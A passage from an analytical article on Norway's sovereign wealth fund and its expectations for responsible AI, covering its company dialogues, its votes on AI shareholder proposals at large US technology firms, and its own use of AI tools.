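Suppose the nurse's bank uses this general-purpose model to decide on loans. The model could write her a fluent explanation of the refusal, but the reasons it gave might not be the ones that determined the result, and then the bank couldn't answer her second question honestly. The bank could avoid this problem by using the large model only to read documents and leaving the decision to a simpler model or a loan officer. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho do not forbid models that nobody can fully explain, but their demands give a bank a reason not to let such a model decide who gets a loan.

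### How precise the demands are

The document sets no metrics or deadlines, provides no template for disclosure, and doesn't say what will happen to a company that ignores its expectations. Under the heading "Developments to watch", NBIM says it will support international standards and regulation, take AI into account in managing its portfolio, and talk to companies about responsible AI, but it gives no dates or numbers for these plans either.

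There are good reasons for some of this imprecision. NBIM wrote one short text for about 9,000 companies, and an error rate that is fine for recommending songs would be reckless for diagnosing cancer. The OECD had much more space in 2026 and still set no general thresholds. It advises companies to set their own and calls due diligence "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". NBIM can also be more exact in private. It says it sets "bespoke objectives" for each company dialogue and tracks the outcomes.

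However, that only helps with the companies NBIM meets, and outsiders depend on what it chooses to report about the results. Suppose two banks write in their annual reports that their AI risk management is robust and proportionate, but one has tested its loan model on twenty groups of customers and the other has only held a meeting. A shareholder could not use the AI view to tell them apart. NBIM would have trouble too, because its quarterly screening relies on figures from outside data providers and the AI view contains no measurable criteria.

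The lack of a stated penalty matters less because NBIM can vote against directors or divest without one. But a board cannot tell from the document which AI failures would lead NBIM to do either.

Because companies vary so much, NBIM had good reason not to set common thresholds, but less reason not to ask for common disclosure. It could have asked every company to publish a list of the AI systems it uses to make decisions about people, with the date of each system's last independent audit. A bank and a mining company could both do that. Other investors have had some success with an even simpler request, that companies publish principles on AI. Anyone can check whether a company has done so, although the principles prove little about how it behaves. According to the OECD, a coalition of investors has approached 44 of 150 companies in a digital inclusion benchmark since 2022, concentrating on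 those without public AI principles. By 2023 another 14 companies had announced such principles, bringing the total to 47, and the OECD gives the investors part of the credit.

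## How the document was received and what the fund did with it

The press mostly relayed the demands in the AI view and added quotations from Tangen, who was much blunter in interviews than in the document. "Boards are absolutely not on top of this," he told the Financial Times, according to The Next Web. Slashdot's *Norway's Oil Fund Is Sending a Message To Companies on AI* (2023) excerpts an article containing the same remark, in which Tangen also compares AI to a rocket on its way into space and says, "We hope we're in Apollo 11, not Challenger."

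The excerpted article ranks the fund among the most advanced of the big traditional investors in publicly stating its views on AI. The praise was for publishing those views, and there was little else to judge in September 2023.

The two accounts differ on Tangen's threat to vote against companies. The Next Web wrote that the fund "would" vote against companies that failed to get AI expertise onto their boards. In the Slashdot excerpt, the fund "could" vote against those that do nothing. The second version is much weaker, because a company could satisfy it with a small step, such as sending its directors on a one-day course. NBIM's later votes fit the weaker version better.

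### Letters, meetings and dialogues

NBIM sent the AI view to the boards of 60 companies, which made up less than 1 percent of the companies in its portfolio but a much larger share of its value. It also joined an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability and a World Economic Forum project on how investors should deal with companies' use of AI. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Long-term ownership in a changing world* (2024), it promoted the view at a financial technology festival in Singapore and spoke there about the opportunities and risks of AI for companies.

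NBIM also discussed AI with companies far more often in 2023. Its report *Responsible investment 2023* lists 120 meetings where AI came up in 2020, 173 in 2021, 177 in 2022 and 631 in 2023, or about 19 percent of all NBIM's company meetings that year.

This increase shouldn't be credited to the AI view, because most of 2023 had passed before NBIM published it, and ChatGPT had by then made AI a subject for nearly every investor. The figures also don't separate meetings about risk from meetings about profit, so a meeting where a portfolio manager asked Nvidia about its expected chip sales would presumably count.

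NBIM followed up more deliberately in 2024 with two thematic dialogues on responsible AI. Its *Thematic dialogues in 2024* describes one with 15 technology and consumer companies, including both developers and users of AI, and another with 11 pharmaceutical and health care services companies. NBIM based both dialogues on its AI view rather than an expectation document.

In both dialogues, NBIM aimed to convey its view on AI, understand how the companies govern AI and manage its risks, and encourage them to carry out due diligence "as appropriate". It can achieve the first two aims without the companies changing anything. NBIM's *Responsible investment 2024* sorts the objectives of the technology and consumer dialogue by progress, from "not achieved" to "achieved", but doesn't identify the objectives in each category. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an achieved objective means that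 a company started testing its models or only that NBIM had explained its view.

NBIM held climate dialogues with 141 companies in 2024, more than five times the number in its AI dialogues, and it reports separately on the objectives that require a company to change something. One of its examples is that a company should set a net zero target, which anyone can check, but it gives no equivalent example for AI.

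In August 2024, during these dialogues, Smith Ihenacho told Reuters that "a lot of competence building needs to be done at board level". She listed the questions that a board should be able to answer, as the Cyprus Mail reported:

- What is the company's policy on AI?
- Is the company high risk or low risk?
- Where does AI meet customers?
- Is the company transparent about it?

She said that with the big technology companies, NBIM spent more time on governance structure, such as whether the board was involved and whether the company had a proper policy.

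These are sensible first questions, and a board that can't answer them has a problem. But they are easy to answer well, and a developer with a policy and an active board could still release a model that gives dangerous medical advice. NBIM would need to ask about test results and incidents to learn of this, and it may have done so in private.

Smith Ihenacho's assessment is also some evidence of the AI view's effect in its first year. Tangen had said that boards were not on top of AI, and a year later she still thought that most had a lot to learn. The view may have had little effect, or boards may have learned something while AI spread faster than they could learn. She named no companies and gave no figures, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

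NBIM's most concrete product in this area concerns children, whom the AI view singles out for particular care. In 2023 NBIM made harm to children in digital environments a priority for its dialogue with companies. It then worked with UNICEF on guidance for companies on reporting their effects on children's rights online, which launched in 2025. UNICEF had reviewed 195 corporate reports and found meaningful disclosure on the subject in only 27 percent, according to Norges Bank Investment Management. The guidance covers much more than AI, but unlike the AI view, it gives companies something specific to report.

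### Votes on AI proposals

Companies' opinions of demands like NBIM's are easiest to see in the United States, where shareholders can put proposals to a vote at annual meetings and boards recommend how to vote. The boards of the large technology companies have generally opposed proposals on AI.

Apple was the first major test after the fund published its view on AI. In February 2024 the pension trust of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, asked the company to report on its use of AI and disclose "any ethical guidelines that the company has adopted", as quoted in PRI's *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*. The request was modest, since it would not have required Apple to adopt any guidelines, but Apple's board advised shareholders to reject it.

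NBIM, then Apple's eighth-largest shareholder, announced in advance that it would support the proposal. Its reason, quoted in MacRumors' *Major Shareholders Planning to Force Apple to Reveal Use of AI* (2024), was that the board should account for the "social consequences of its operations and products".

The proposal failed with 37.5 percent of the vote. In ESG Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors*, Lindsey Stewart of the research firm Morningstar called this fairly strong support. Stewart thought BlackRock, Vanguard and Berkshire Hathaway were unlikely to have voted for it. Together, the three owned about a fifth of Apple, so close to half of the other shareholders' votes may have been in favour.

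Many other investors also supported proposals on AI. Sustainalytics' *Proxy Voting Insights Investor Views on AI Oversight 2025* (2025) found that 15 such proposals at US companies received average adjusted support of 30 percent, compared with 16 percent for 400 environmental and social proposals in the 2024 voting year. Twelve of the 15 were at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

NBIM did not support every proposal with AI in its title, as its votes at four of these companies show.

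| Meeting | What the proposal asked for | NBIM's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | For |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | For |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on how it sources data for AI | Against |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the risks of AI tools for oil and gas production | Against |
| Meta, May 2026 | AI data privacy impact assessment | For |
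| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on customer data privacy risks | For |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Outside assessment of its work against AI misinformation | For |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Against |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on improper use of external data for AI | Against |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Two reports on the energy and water that AI requires | Against |

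NBIM backed five of the ten shareholder proposals at Meta, according to The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment*. At Amazon, NBIM voted against the board on five resolutions in 2024, all over sustainability reporting, but it does not say whether any of them concerned AI.

For every sustainability proposal, NBIM asks whether the topic matters for the company's value or risks, whether the proposal would micromanage the company, and whether the company is already doing enough. It opposed the proposal for an oil and gas report at Microsoft because it did not consider the topic important to the company's value or risks. It opposed the proposals on data sourcing, energy and water because the companies did not appear to have significant gaps in how they managed or reported those risks.

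The votes in favour fit the AI view well. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho had named misinformation and privacy among the risks of AI, and an outside assessment of Alphabet's work against misinformation is close to the independent verification they asked for. The votes on data are harder to reconcile with the AI view, which asks companies to explain how they trained their systems. Large developers have been secretive about the sources of their training data. NBIM may have thought that the proposals were badly written or that the companies disclosed enough, but it gave only its standard explanation, without specifying what they disclosed. Other shareholders seem to have been unenthusiastic too. A similar proposal at Apple in 2025 got 11.57 percent support, according to PRI.

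The vote on Alphabet's audit committee is defensible even though board accountability comes first in the AI view, because a board can oversee AI properly without writing it into one committee's charter. NBIM's published reason was again that it saw no significant gaps, this time in Alphabet's handling of AI risk. But at the same meeting NBIM found Alphabet's disclosure on misinformation and customer data inadequate. It is fair to ask how NBIM can be confident in the board's oversight of AI while it thinks the company tells shareholders too little about what its AI does.

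### Alphabet and governments that use its technology

The customer data proposal at Alphabet attracted the most attention. More than 40 investors, led by Zevin Asset Management, wanted a report on how gaps in the company's governance could let governments use its cloud and AI products for surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting. They cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). The investors became more worried in 2025, when Google replaced a pledge not to pursue weapons and certain surveillance technology with a general commitment to develop AI "responsibly".

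They asked whether Google can see what a government does with Google's cloud and AI tools, and whether the company would step in if it found misuse. This is the hardest form of the AI value chain problem, because the customer is a state and may insist on secrecy.

Alphabet replied that it already had a "robust, multi-layered framework for data privacy and security" and that its disclosures gave "meaningful transparency". This closely resembles the wording of the AI view, which asks for robust risk management and transparency. A company can evidently use NBIM's vocabulary to argue that it has nothing more to report. The Anti-Defamation League and the investment adviser JLens also opposed the proposal, arguing that it singled out Israel.

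NBIM's support mattered to the investors behind the proposal. They held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, while NBIM's stake was worth about $66 billion if it owned its usual 1.5 percent of the company. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin told Nolan that the announcement showed "it's not Zevin and a handful of investors picking on Alphabet". NBIM's support was probably more useful to them because it does not coordinate its votes with other investors.

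All ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet failed. There was little doubt that they would, because the founders hold a special class of shares that carries most of the votes. Proposals at such companies can embarrass the board, but they cannot pass if the founders oppose them. Meta has a similar structure, and a proposal there on oversight of AI data use got 10.2 percent of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*.

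NBIM had reached a different conclusion at Microsoft in late 2025. It voted against a human rights proposal there after reports that the Israeli military had used the company's technology for mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway sovereign wealth fund backs Microsoft over Israel human rights concerns*. Microsoft had by then disabled some of the software involved. That may explain the difference, since a company that has found and acted on misuse has partly answered the question investors later put to Alphabet.

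### The threat to vote against directors

NBIM has repeatedly voted for more disclosure on AI. These votes differ from what Tangen threatened in 2023, which was to vote against companies whose boards had failed to deal with AI. Shareholders usually do that by opposing directors.

At Microsoft in December 2024, Norges Bank Investment Management supported 11 of the 12 directors and opposed only Satya Nadella, because he was both chair and chief executive. At Alphabet in 2026 it supported all ten directors, though at the same meeting it wanted more disclosure on misinformation and customer data. At Meta it withheld its vote from John Elkann because it thought he had too little time for the job. AI expertise was not a factor in any of these decisions.

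The large AI developers are the companies most likely to have directors who understand AI, so they are a poor test of NBIM's threat to vote against directors. NBIM may have carried it out over AI at one of the thousands of other companies it owns. But it has used this method much more visibly on climate, voting against directors at 22 companies in 2023. It has also written that holding boards directly accountable for climate risk is more effective than voting on individual climate plans. By the same reasoning, voting against the chair of a negligent board should do more for responsible AI than voting for another report.

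NBIM supported 23 percent of sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 34 percent the year before, according to IPE. But in 2026 it supported three proposals on AI and data at Meta and Alphabet, which suggests that it still takes these subjects seriously.

### AI as the fund's own tool

The emphasis of NBIM's annual reports changed between 2023 and 2025. Responsible AI was one of three highlights in the 2023 report, and Tangen wrote in his preface that managing the risks of AI was as important as using it. The 2025 highlights include an item called "Better through AI", about how the technology helps NBIM make investment and risk decisions. Tangen's preface that year discusses AI only as a tool for analysing risk, assessing investments and evaluating NBIM's dialogue with companies.

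NBIM began using machine learning in 2022, before it published its AI view, for its yearly check of companies' sustainability reporting. It could then collect data on more than 6,000 companies. In its report for 2023, it admitted that there was "still a way to go" before it had consistent data across all its expectations. By 2025 it was also building AI tools to help staff prepare for company meetings.

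AI tools could help NBIM follow the many companies it does not meet. A model could read 8,000 annual reports and list the companies that use AI to make decisions about people but mention no audits. However, it would find only what companies choose to report, so a company with carefully drafted disclosures might look better than one with better-built AI systems.

NBIM may have kept talking to companies about AI despite the new emphasis. It listed both AI dialogues as ongoing at the end of 2024, but its table of meetings by topic for that year had no row for AI, while subjects as narrow as deforestation and ocean sustainability had their own. NBIM may have counted the AI meetings under consumer interests, data privacy or human rights. A missing category is therefore weak evidence that a dialogue has ended. NBIM discussed AI at Arendal Week again in 2025. Its highlights include no account of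 what the 26 companies did after the talks.

### Evidence that dialogue and voting work

The best evidence on NBIM's influence concerns votes in general rather than AI. The study of its advance announcements found that opposition to management rose by 3 percentage points on average. A 2024 extension of the study found that more directors left companies in the two years after elections in which NBIM had opposed proposals. NBIM may have contributed to that, but it tends to oppose companies that already have problems, and their directors might have left anyway.

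Three percentage points of support would not have changed the outcome of any of the AI votes described here, but they could still matter to a board that sees support for a proposal rise from one year to the next and decides to publish something before it loses a vote.

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) found that 44 percent of the companies it wrote to about poor reporting in 2022 improved their reporting the following year, and that companies it had contacted improved more than others. This is encouraging, but NBIM writes to the companies with the weakest reporting, which have the most room to improve. A fairer test would compare them with companies whose reporting was equally weak but that got no letter.

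Two of NBIM's long dialogues suggest when talking to a company helps. NBIM met the Indian agrochemical company UPL and its seed subsidiary eleven times over five years about child labour in their supply chain. Norges Bank's Executive Board concluded in 2023 that the two companies had done enough to reduce the risk. NBIM also talked with Shell and Eni for about ten years about oil spills in the Niger Delta. Both companies reduced spills from their own operations, but neither meaningfully reduced spills from theft and sabotage.

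If AI works the same way, NBIM should have more success with harm that a company can prevent by itself, such as discrimination by a model that a lender failed to test, than with harm caused by outsiders, such as criminals who use a chatbot to write convincing fraud messages. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can restrict a chatbot more easily than an oil company can guard hundreds of kilometres of pipeline.

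NBIM can also file its own proposals, and first did so in 2023. All seven that it filed in 2023 and 2024 were about climate. In 2024 it withdrew two after the companies agreed to disclose more, and a third, at the pipeline company Kinder Morgan, got about 31 percent of the vote. These proposals asked for targets for cutting emissions. NBIM could file similarly specific proposals on AI, for example by asking a health insurer to publish how often its staff overturn decisions made by AI.

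### The ethics review and the new strategy

Such pressure became politically harder to exert in 2025. Some US lawmakers sharply criticised the fund after it sold its shares in Caterpillar over Israel's use of the company's products. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that Norway then paused the work of the Council on Ethics while it reviewed the guidelines. Without the council's recommendations, NBIM had to rely on dialogue, votes and risk-based divestment, which makes its vote at Alphabet more significant.

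NBIM also adopted a new strategy for responsible investment, which it says links ownership work more closely to investment decisions and focuses on "what is financially material". AI should remain on the agenda under that test, but NBIM may find it easier to justify talks about security failures than about discrimination, for which the financial case is weaker.
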